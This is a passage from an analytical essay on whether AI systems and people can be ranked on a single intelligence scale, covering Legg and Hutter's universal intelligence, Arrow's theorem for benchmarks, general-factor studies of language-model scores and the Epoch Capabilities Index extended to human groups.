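Suppose we compare two systems on *d* independent abilities, with no ties, and each system has an even chance of being better at each ability. Each system has a 1/2^*d* probability of being better at all of them, so the probability that one dominates the other is 2/2^*d*, or 2^(1−*d*). This is 1/2 for two abilities, 1/4 for three and 1/512 for ten.

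Positive correlations between abilities raise these chances. If abilities follow a bell curve and every pair correlates at 0.5, the probability that one of two systems beats the other on all *d* abilities is 2/(*d* + 1). For ten abilities, that is about 18%, compared with 0.2% if the abilities are independent. The gaps between the two systems then behave like the gaps between *d* independent random numbers and one extra number drawn from the same bell curve. These gaps all have the same sign only if the extra number is the smallest or largest of the *d* + 1.

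Even so, dominance leaves most pairs unranked at that level of correlation. These figures assume that systems are drawn at random, but companies usually build a new model to be better than the old one, so a model may dominate its predecessor more often than the figures suggest. As D shows, a comparison can also be clear without dominance.

### Universal intelligence

The most ambitious attempt to find weights that don't depend on human interests comes from the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence much as Chilson and Schwitzgebel do, as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. But they also think that mathematics can tell us how much each environment should count, and that we can then compare all agents on a single scale. Their formula is:

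Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program.
- μ is an environment. It receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, and the rewards represent the goal.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is never more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
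- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and an 11-bit environment has a weight of 1/2,048.

Υ(π), the universal intelligence of the agent, is its weighted total over all these environments.

Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many of them. Equal weights might also erase the differences between agents. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, any two search methods do equally well on average over all possible problems of a certain kind if every problem has equal weight. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because its weights are unequal.

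Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. An intelligence test that treats 10 as correct rewards the use of Occam's razor, and they want their measure to do the same.

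The measure gives sensible results in easy cases. Deep Blue scores very low because it fails in nearly every environment except chess. A very basic program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation scores higher, because it can learn a little in many environments. But humans have no special place in the measure. Legg and Hutter don't know how well a person would score, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might compare well with humans, since much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses.

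Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) notes that this makes it hard to build a practical test. This isn't a serious objection to the claim that there is a natural scale, because a quantity may be real even if we can only estimate it.

The choice of Occam's razor is more doubtful. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of measuring decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Even if an agent should expect simple explanations to be true, it does not follow that success in simple worlds is a larger part of intelligence. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an agent with good knowledge of Earth would do better on Earth than the agent with the highest possible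 Υ, which starts with no such knowledge.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language we write it in. The formula uses the language of a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. A world that takes a few bits to describe on one machine may take many more on another.

Switching reference machines changes complexity by at most a constant number of bits, because any reference machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length. This change hardly matters for some purposes, but Legg and Hutter accept that it can affect which of two agents scores higher. Suppose that our three kinds of work are environments, and that on one machine programming takes 100 bits to describe and customer service takes 102. Programming then has four times the weight of customer service, and A beats B. If switching machines changes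 the length of each description by two bits, to 102 for programming and 100 for customer service, B wins.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found that the dependence can be extreme. Their example was AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined, which gets the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. Whatever first action AIXI chooses, there is a possible world in which that action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. We can choose the weights so that this world has 99.9% of the total. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

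They also proved that for any agent a computer could run, even one that always does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as we like. Such a machine gives most of the weight to a world that punishes any departure from that agent's behaviour.

These rigged machines look unnatural, as Leike and Hutter acknowledge. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and nothing in the later proofs rules this out. But excluding the rigged machines requires a way to tell which machines are natural. One researcher tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate each other, but the calculation had no solution. We could instead require that a machine be easy to imitate on some standard machine, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that we would then have to choose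 the standard machine. The same work contrasts this problem with prediction, where changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. An agent that acts may never recover from a bad start, because a single action can prevent it from ever having the experiences that would correct it.

Leike and Hutter also show that no agent dominates any other over the set of all computable environments. Wherever two agents would act differently, one environment rewards the first agent's action forever and punishes the second's, and another does the reverse. An agent can therefore be "better at everything" only if we limit which environments count. C dominated A and B only because we tested them on three sensible kinds of work.

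### Arrow's theorem and benchmarks

Another way to avoid choosing weights is to let each task vote. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat AI models as candidates and tasks as voters. Each task ranks the models from best to worst, and a rule combines these rankings into an overall order. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that voting rules of this kind face a basic limit. Applied to benchmarks with at least three models and three tasks, his theorem says that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

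- No single task settles the overall order whatever the other tasks say.
- A model that beats another on every task also ranks above it overall.
- The order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each task, and not on which other models are in the list.
- The rule works for every possible combination of task rankings.

Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks and three models, P, Q and R. From best to worst, the order is P, Q, R on four tasks, Q, R, P on three, and R, P, Q on two. A common rule ranks models by how often each beats another. P and Q have 10 wins each and R has 7, so P and Q tie. Suppose a fourth model, S, loses to Q on all nine tasks but beats P on three of them. With S included, P has 16 wins and Q has 19, so Q is now ahead of P, although their order has not changed on any task.

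A majority vote on each pair of models would avoid this problem but produce a cycle with no best model, because P beats Q on six of the nine tasks, Q beats R on seven, and R beats P on five.

The theorem applies only to rules that use rankings alone. A benchmark that averages scores also uses the size of the gaps, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But averaging brings back the weighting problem, because it assumes that a gap of ten points means the same on every task, though ten points may be easy to gain on one and very hard on another.

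Zhang and Hardt therefore also studied average scores, by calculating the effect of replacing some of a benchmark's correct answers with random ones. This keeps the models in the same order on each task but shrinks the gaps between them, which lowers the task's weight in the average. They searched for the replacements that would change the overall ranking most. On OpenLLM, a leaderboard with varied tasks, one model moved by 86% of the length of the list. On SuperGLUE, whose tasks are more alike, the largest move was 33%. These worst cases allow some tasks to lose nearly all their weight. But even when every task kept at least half of its original answers, a model on OpenLLM moved by 45%.

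Across seven benchmarks that average scores, rankings were more unstable when the tasks disagreed more. The correlation was 0.96 on one measure of instability and 0.77 on another. The relation was weaker across eleven benchmarks that use rankings, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.50. These results support the weighting premise for varied sets of tasks and show why it matters less when tasks agree.

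Arrow's theorem leaves room for coherent rankings of AI systems, because it requires a rule that works for every possible combination of rankings, and real combinations may be more orderly. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) covers cases in which different measures of one model's performance, such as accuracy, speed and length of output, serve as the voters. If the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure's ranking peaks at one point and falls with distance from it, majority votes between pairs of models never go in a circle.

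They tested this on HELM MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects. The condition held for every subject in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures, or about 41%. They also found circular rankings in 51 of the 57 subjects. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each on two of three measures.

The orderly cases give the linear model only limited support. Models could be arranged on a line from small and fast to large and accurate, with each measure peaking at one point. Majority voting then produces a coherent compromise between speed and accuracy, but that compromise isn't a quantity that both of them measure.

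### Weights chosen for a purpose

A defender of rankings can choose weights to suit a purpose instead of claiming that any are natural. If we want to know how much human work an AI system could do, we can weight each task by the time people spend on it. Statistical offices similarly weight prices by household spending when they measure inflation. The resulting figures are still useful even though a student and a pensioner buy different things.

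In AI research, *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) takes this approach, proposing ways to combine scores according to the preferences of the people who will use a system. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose measuring *generality* instead of intelligence, starting from a model's expected score on tasks drawn from some chosen distribution. A task that comes up twice as often counts twice as much, so choosing the distribution amounts to choosing the weights. They say that evaluators need only a diverse and representative sample of tasks, but without a purpose we can't say what the sample should represent.

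Even a clear purpose may not determine the weights. Suppose people spend 30% of their working hours on programming, 50% on customer service and 20% on scheduling, but programming accounts for 50% of wages and customer service for only 30%. B is then the better worker if we weight tasks by hours, but A is better if we weight them by wages. The weights also change as AI improves. If programmers hand most of their work to A, people will spend fewer hours on programming, and A's score by hours will fall even though A is no worse. We could prevent this by fixing the weights at a past date, but they would gradually stop matching the work people do. Developers can also use published weights to choose which tasks to train on, and *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats training on a benchmark's own data as a way of manipulating the vote.

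A single number can also hide differences that matter for a given purpose. Dhar and colleagues point out that two models can have the same average score even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. An employer could check the hard tasks by hand and trust the second model with the rest, but would have to check the first model's easy work too. Dhar and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report how success changes with difficulty, as well as the average.

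Appealing to a purpose preserves many useful rankings, but it means accepting the main point of the weighting premise. "More intelligent" becomes "better for this purpose", and another purpose may reverse the order. It also means giving up a scale for all intelligent beings. A ranking by office work would put dogs and octopuses together at the bottom, without showing which of them is more intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept every such ranking, since they describe general intelligence as "always relative to the range of goals and environments of interest".

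A defender of the linear model can still reply that the choice of purpose rarely matters. If systems that are good at programming are nearly always good at customer service and scheduling too, ranking by hours and ranking by wages will usually put the same system first, and pairs like A and B will be rare. We can find out whether this is true only by checking how the scores of real systems vary together, not by arguing about weights.

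## The general factor in AI test scores

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists call this pattern the *positive manifold*. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) put the average correlation between people's scores on two such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. They also cite studies that found the pattern in orangutans, dogs and deer.

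Language models show it too, usually with higher correlations. This helps defenders of the linear model, because the choice of weights matters less when correlations are higher. But the correlations might come from something other than a shared ability, such as newer models being better at nearly everything.

### How to extract a general factor

The *general factor* is the single variable that best summarises a set of positively correlated scores. In human testing, psychologists call it g. The simplest way to find it is principal component analysis:

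1. Rescale each test so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Variance measures how widely the scores spread.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of tests.
3. Find the weighted sum of the tests on which the test-takers differ most. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise we could increase the spread just by using bigger weights.

This weighted sum is the first component, and its variance is the first *eigenvalue*. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier components. The eigenvalues add up to the number of tests, so dividing the first eigenvalue by the number of tests gives the first component's share of the total variance.

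Suppose there are three tests and every pair correlates at 0.5. The first eigenvalue is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, and the other two are 0.5 each. The first component therefore covers 2/3 of the variance. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would cover only 1/3. For *K* tests where every pair correlates at *r*, the share is (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*. With correlations of 0.5, the share is 67% for three tests but 55% for ten, so we can't directly compare shares from sets of different sizes. Factor analysis, a related method, is meant to separate what the tests have in common from the noise in each one.

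Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives 40–60% as the typical share for humans and cites a finding that g-factors from independently constructed sets of tests correlate above 0.95. For humans, this is a good reply to the weighting argument, since different sets of tests rank people in nearly the same order. But all these sets contain the kinds of test that psychologists like to use. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, notes that designers of IQ tests avoid questions that depend on specialised knowledge, which removes some of the unevenness between people.

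### What g might be

Spearman thought g was a single capacity, a kind of "mental energy" that every test draws on. Later researchers proposed explaining g by the brain's processing speed, the efficiency of its neurons, or a particular network of brain regions.

In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that positive correlations can arise without a single general capacity. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated processes, each working better in some people than in others, and every test uses a random 50 of them. Two tests will then share about 25 processes. If a score is the sum of the processes its test uses, the correlation between the two tests is about 25/50, or 0.5, which is close to the human average. The scores will show a general factor, but it will come only from the overlap between tests.

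A third explanation is that abilities help each other develop. A child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, learns more words and facts from reading, and can then understand maths problems written in words better. Even if these abilities are unrelated at first, they may correlate strongly by adulthood.

All three explanations predict a positive manifold, so we can't tell which is right from finding that pattern. Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychometric g, which is a statistical summary, from psychological g, which would be a cause. Like psychometric g, a stock-market index is a summary. It falls when most shares fall, but it doesn't make them fall. Someone who accepts Thomson's explanation can use g to predict exam results while denying that g is a quantity people have.

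Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a single cause behind the scores would partly solve the linear model's problem of choosing weights. A summary of the scores wouldn't, because its weights depend on which tests are in the set.

Some psychologists have proposed using "artificial general intelligence" to mean the positive manifold itself rather than human-level ability. Ilić and Gignac explain that people at every ability level show general intelligence in this sense, so AI systems might too. Oddly, this definition means that a group of very weak models could show general intelligence but a single brilliant model could not, because we can't calculate a correlation from one test-taker.

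### From three factors to one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied these methods to the scores of 29 language models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. But the best-fitting solution had three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and the ability to predict the next word of a text. Together, these explained 82% of the variance. The statistical fit was poor because there were so few models, though a second method better suited to small samples sorted the tasks into similar groups.

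Three factors can coexist with a general one. Burnell and colleagues found correlations of 0.22 to 0.51 between the factors. An average correlation of 0.56 across 27 tasks also guarantees that a single component would cover at least 58% of the variance, by the formula above. We can therefore describe the same data as one general factor or as three related abilities, depending on how much detail we want.

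Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on next-word prediction (−0.50), a difference that a single score would have hidden.

Ilić and Gignac studied far more models. In March 2024, they downloaded results for 3,862 from Hugging Face, where developers share models. Many were near copies of each other, and counting them separately would exaggerate the evidence, so Ilić and Gignac reduced the sample to 591. Their 12 tests were meant to cover fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematical knowledge. They found a positive manifold, a general factor, and a smaller factor that combined specialised knowledge with reading and writing. According to Krakauer, the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance.

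It is unclear what some of these tests measure. Ilić and Gignac count HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short story, as a test of fluid reasoning. Burnell and colleagues labelled it domain knowledge, but in their results it grouped with comprehension. Ilić and Gignac also leave open whether language models show intelligence or only achievement, like that of a student who has practised every type of exam question.

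Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) analysed newer benchmarks and found that the first component covered about half of the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar. A second component was on the border of statistical significance. Its weights were positive for tasks in which a model operates a computer or works through a long project, and negative for tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". The result is a little uncertain because many scores were missing and Epoch AI replaced them with estimates from similar models.

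In a more recent analysis, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a stronger general factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. To decide how many factors to keep, they used parallel analysis, which compares the eigenvalues of the real data with those of random data. Only the first eigenvalue was larger than chance would explain.

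They also gave about ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. But one test, a picture version of Raven's matrices, correlated with that average at only 0.09. The test-taker works out the rule behind a grid of patterns and fills in the missing one, and psychologists treat this as a standard measure of fluid intelligence. With about ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is weak evidence. Still, it suggests that the general factor might shrink if benchmark designers chose different tests.

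These correlations also let us estimate how often two benchmarks rank two models differently. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 means that two benchmarks put a random pair of models in the same order about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The other quarter of pairs would change places, as A and B did. These reversals are more common among models with similar scores, which are often the ones that buyers want to compare. An average over many benchmarks is more stable than any single one.

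### The rise and fall of the factor

Krakauer asks whether the general factor has changed over time. He collected scores for 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so his main analysis uses the 19 models with results on all of these five benchmarks:

- MMLU, which tests general knowledge
- GSM8K, which consists of grade-school maths problems
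- MATH, which consists of competition maths problems
- HumanEval, which tests coding
- GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions

The first component explained 90% of the variance. Its weights on the five benchmarks were nearly equal, between 0.44 and 0.46, so after rescaling, a model's score on the component is almost the same as its plain average across the benchmarks. An equally weighted average is therefore close to the best single summary of these five benchmarks, but this doesn't establish that they are the right ones to use.

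Krakauer also calculates an *effective dimension*, which estimates how many separate directions the scores vary in. If the eigenvalues are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the formula is:

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If five tests were unrelated, every eigenvalue would be 1 and d would be 25/5 = 5. If they all measured the same thing, one eigenvalue would be 5, the rest would be 0, and d would be 25/25 = 1. Krakauer's eigenvalues are 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. Their squares sum to about 20.39, so d is 25/20.39, or about 1.23. (The published eigenvalues sum to 5.03 instead of 5, but using that total hardly changes the answer.) These 19 models therefore differ almost entirely along one line.

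He also writes that the effective dimension rose to 1.9 with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This can't be right for the same 19 models. If the first component covers 90% of the variance, the effective dimension can't be more than 1/0.9², or about 1.23.

Much of the 90% arises because the models span more than two years of rapid progress, and any two skills that improve over the same period will correlate. Shoe size and vocabulary correlate among children aged 4 to 14 in the same way, because both increase with age. To correct for this, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed each model's distance above or below it. The first component then covered 77%. All ten correlations were still positive, though their average fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Models that score above the trend on one benchmark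 therefore tend to do so on the others. The weakest correlation, 0.47, was between grade-school maths and graduate science. At that level, the two benchmarks would put only about two pairs of models in three in the same order.

He then divided the models into four generations and analysed each one separately, without GPQA Diamond:

| Period | Number of models | Variance covered by the first component |
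|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 64% because companies all began by building bigger models with more data, which improved everything together, and later began to specialise. But the last group has only four models. With random scores for four models on four tests, the first component would on average cover more than half of the variance, so we can learn very little from the 64%. Krakauer acknowledges that he can't confirm a second factor with so few models. When he instead added models one at a time to a single pool, the first component always covered more than 90%, with a peak of 95.5% in early 2024 and 93.3% at the end. The pool may hide a recent change, however, because it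 includes all the older models.

The fall between the two middle groups, from 92% to 77%, is better supported, as it rests on all five benchmarks and seven models in each group. Specialisation is one possible cause, but these benchmarks were also becoming too easy. When the best models all score close to full marks, the differences between them are small and depend more on luck, which lowers the correlations even if no company has specialised.

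Krakauer finds further signs of specialisation when he subtracts the general factor from the scores. Seven of the ten correlations between the remainders are negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that improving one ability weakens another. But the subtraction itself produces most of this pattern. Because the five weights are nearly equal, subtracting the factor is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average, so a model that is above its average on some tests must be below it on others. With five tests that vary about equally, this makes the average correlation about −0.25. A model could be the best of all at coding and still have a negative remainder for it, if its lead on the other tests is even larger.

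Competition maths scores correlate with graduate science scores at 0.59, and grade-school maths scores correlate with coding scores at 0.53. These pairings might reflect a real difference between hard reasoning and carrying out familiar steps reliably. But the correlation between competition maths and graduate science was 0.92 in the second generation and 0.13 in the third, so it may depend on which models were in the sample.

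### Why the scores rise together

Even models released in the same month differ in many ways that could affect all their scores, most obviously in size. Burnell and colleagues found that larger models did better on all three factors they identified, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.70.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies mostly reflects model size. A test has *construct validity* if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Kearns thinks the usual methods fail to show this for AI because psychologists designed them for people, who have no equivalent of a model's known number of parameters (the values it learns in training). His statistical model allows size to affect a language model's abilities, and those abilities to affect its scores, with some measurement error. On a large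 set of public results, it fits the data better than ordinary factor analysis, after adjusting for the number of assumptions in each, and the dominant factor disappears. The statistical model also predicts scores on unfamiliar tests better than methods that rely on size but ignore measurement error.

Model size is a poor measure of intelligence, because a new small model can beat an old large one. A defender of the linear model could still cite this result, since size may be the single cause that the argument about weights requires. But size doesn't explain why larger models improve at so many tasks. They may have more of one underlying ability, or more room for many separate ones.

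Epoch AI describes these as two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths.

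In the deep world, we can expect a model with a higher general score to be better even at tasks that nobody trained it for. In the contingent world, we can predict little about such tasks from its score, and broad progress would stop if developers could no longer afford to work on everything. The best way to tell the two worlds apart would be to test models on an unusual task that no developer had prepared for. But outsiders rarely know what a model's training data included, so it's hard to be sure that a task is new to it.

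Training data creates a similar problem. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which cover some subjects heavily and others hardly at all. Two benchmarks may draw on some of the same material, which could make their scores correlate for a reason close to Thomson's.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Researchers tend to drop a test once every leading model passes it and to publish new ones that separate the current models. Developers then try to improve their models' scores on those tests, whereas nobody redesigns people to do better on the next IQ test. If benchmark designers mostly choose tasks at which the newest models have just begun to succeed, scores will seem to rise together partly because of that choice.

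### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index turns the general factor into a published ranking. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind it to solve a practical problem. Benchmarks soon become too easy, so old and new models have often never taken the same test. Their formula is:

score = σ(α(C − D))

- C is the capability of the model.
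- D is the difficulty of the benchmark.
- α is the slope of the benchmark, which determines how sharply it separates models of similar capability.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%.

If α is 1 and the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the gap is 0 and the expected score is 50%. A gap of −1 gives 27% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. If α is 2, a gap of 1 gives 88%.

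Suppose an old model scores 88% on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0, and a new model scores 27% on a hard benchmark with a difficulty of 4, both with a slope of 1. The old model's capability is 0 + 2 = 2 and the new model's is 4 − 1 = 3. The new model is more capable, although its score is much lower and the two have no test in common. In practice, nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the known scores. This works only if enough models have taken both easy and hard benchmarks.

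Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. They saw some specialisation in the errors. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

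They admit that a single number can't really capture a model's capabilities and say they assumed for simplicity that it could. They point out that if someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, the method would count it almost twice. Splitting customer service into phone calls and emails changed the ranking of A and B in the same way. Epoch AI says the index gives more weight to benchmarks that carry more signal. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but a benchmark can separate models very well without being important to anyone.

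### Order without distances

The numbers on the index are partly a matter of convention, because we can add the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or stretch the whole scale and flatten the slopes to match, without changing any predicted score. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150. This is as harmless as choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and Epoch AI doesn't claim that a score of 150 means anything by itself. But it does call the scale linear and says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150, which would make the index an interval scale.

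Lewis accepts that the index puts models in roughly the right order, but argues that the sizes of the gaps come from the S-shaped (logistic) curve, which Epoch AI chose by convention. Suppose one model improves from 27% to 50% on a benchmark, and another from 88% to 98%. With the logistic curve and a slope of 1, the first gains 1 unit of capability and the second gains 1.9. With a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the second gain is less than half the first, because the second model improved by 10 percentage points and the first by 23. The order of the models is the same either way. Lewis says that Ho and colleagues tried both shapes, and that both fit the data about equally well.

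He regards this as a fairly minor problem for the overall trend. Models' index values correlate with their ranks at about 0.97, so graphs of progress look much the same with either. His more serious objection is that the formula assumes a curve of the same shape for every benchmark. Without that assumption, we can't tell whether models improved faster or the tests changed. Any change to the index values that keeps the models in order would then fit equally well, so the index would be only an ordinal scale.

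In a disputed result, Ho and colleagues found that the capabilities of leading models rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Reasoning models arrived later that year, so a real acceleration is plausible. But many new benchmarks also appeared from 2024, and most tested the strengths of reasoning models: maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis calculates that these benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. Adding them may have tilted the index towards what the new models did best. He calls his evidence far from conclusive, because the formula is supposed to allow for different slopes and may have measured a real acceleration correctly.

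The same progress can look even more different on another scale. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long people need for the tasks that a model completes half of the time. This *time horizon* has grown exponentially, while the Epoch index has risen in roughly a straight line. Epoch AI reports that when it launched the index, five extra points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon.

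Time has a true zero, but Lewis shows with an example that the time horizon can't be a direct measure of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 719. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, this single update would have been a bigger advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. He suggests that the exponential growth in time horizons comes from how long people take to do the tasks, because each equal step in difficulty multiplies the time they need. If so, steady improvement in models would produce that growth.

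Lewis also considers whether better benchmarks could provide a true interval scale. If every benchmark had the same slope, each extra unit of capability would multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same amount, as with chess ratings. But the scale would measure the ability to answer benchmark questions. Being good at chess more or less means winning games, whereas answering exam questions is only part of being good at maths.

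He thinks g and the Epoch index work as well as they do because human brains resemble each other and so do language models. He expects the general factor would be weaker if we gave AI benchmarks to people or IQ tests to language models. None of the factor analyses above included a person, an octopus or a chess engine, so they support a rough ranking of language models but don't test the linear model's claim about all intelligent beings.

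## Humans and AI systems on one axis

A general factor only summarises how the test-takers in one sample differ, so it can rank language models well and still be useless for ranking them against people. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) reports that scores on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, correlated at 0.72 with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, across 34 models from ten developers. A model that beats another at programming therefore probably beats it at science too. But the sample contained no people, so we can't infer that someone who is worse than a model at science is also worse at programming.

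Suppose three models score 10%, 20% and 30% on visual puzzles, and 50%, 70% and 90% on science questions. The two scores are perfectly correlated. If we add one person who scores 95% on the puzzles and 25% on the science questions, the correlation drops to −0.67. The person and the best model both average 60% when the tests are weighted equally, so even a slight change in the weights would rank one above the other.

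### People on the capabilities index

In March 2026, General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* put people on the same scale as models. It used the method behind the Epoch index, which predicts a score from a test-taker's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. It treated each group of people as another model. With all 38 benchmarks included, average people ranked above experts.

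This happened because most of the test-takers are models, so a benchmark counts as difficult if models do badly on it. Suppose the method gives a puzzle benchmark a difficulty of 4 and a science benchmark a difficulty of 2, both with a slope of 1. If average people score 95% on the puzzles, their estimated capability is about 7. If experts score 80% on the science questions, their estimated capability is about 3.4. The experts might do just as well on the puzzles, but nobody has tested them.

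Missing scores caused part of the problem. When the lab filled some gaps with estimates, most expert groups moved back above average people, though average people still ranked higher than they should. The lab's main analysis therefore left out eight benchmarks that people find easy and models had found hard. The remaining technical and scientific benchmarks put the groups in a sensible order, with average people at 0.55, people with advanced training in other fields at 1.54, experts at 2.54 and top performers at 4.53. Gemini 2.5 Pro tied with the experts, and GPT-5 scored slightly higher, at 2.81.

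A reader objected that AI can't have passed average people and experts, since both are still employable. The lab replied that its claim covers only closed-ended technical questions. With that limit, the ranking is reasonable, but it is a ranking for a particular purpose, like the rankings based on office work.

Even with more data, the index could not have placed humans and AI models on a single axis across all benchmarks. Its formula implies that a more capable test-taker does better on every benchmark, apart from noise. But three volunteers got everything right on VPCT, a set of visual puzzles, while skilled people with PhD-level training in other subjects scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing gives 25%. Many models do badly on tests like VPCT and well on tests like GPQA Diamond, so they rank below humans on one kind of test and above them on the other, which the formula doesn't allow.

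### Four axes instead of one

By September 2026, the lab had built a version with four axes. In simplified form, it predicts scores as follows:

score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b)

- θ₁ to θ₄ are the test-taker's four abilities.
- a₁ to a₄ show how much the benchmark depends on each ability. They are all positive.
- b is the difficulty of the benchmark.
- g is the score that guessing would give, such as 25% on a test with four options.
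- σ is the same S-shaped curve as before.

An example with just two abilities shows how this allows both orders. A person has 2 in puzzles and 0 in science, and a model has 0 in puzzles and 2 in science. On a puzzle benchmark with weights close to 2 and 0, a difficulty of 2 and no guessing, the person should score about 88% and the model 12%. On a four-option science benchmark with the weights swapped, the person should score about 34% and the model 91%.

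Because the formula adds the abilities together, a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The lab also tried a version in which each benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

The lab fitted nine human tiers alongside the models. Average people, skilled generalists and domain experts each have one tier for individuals and another for committees, whose scores come from majority votes or panels. The other three tiers are top performers and two groups of high-school students. The lab named the axes after looking at which benchmarks depended on each one:

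| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT | Probably above average people and near skilled generalists, but below experts |
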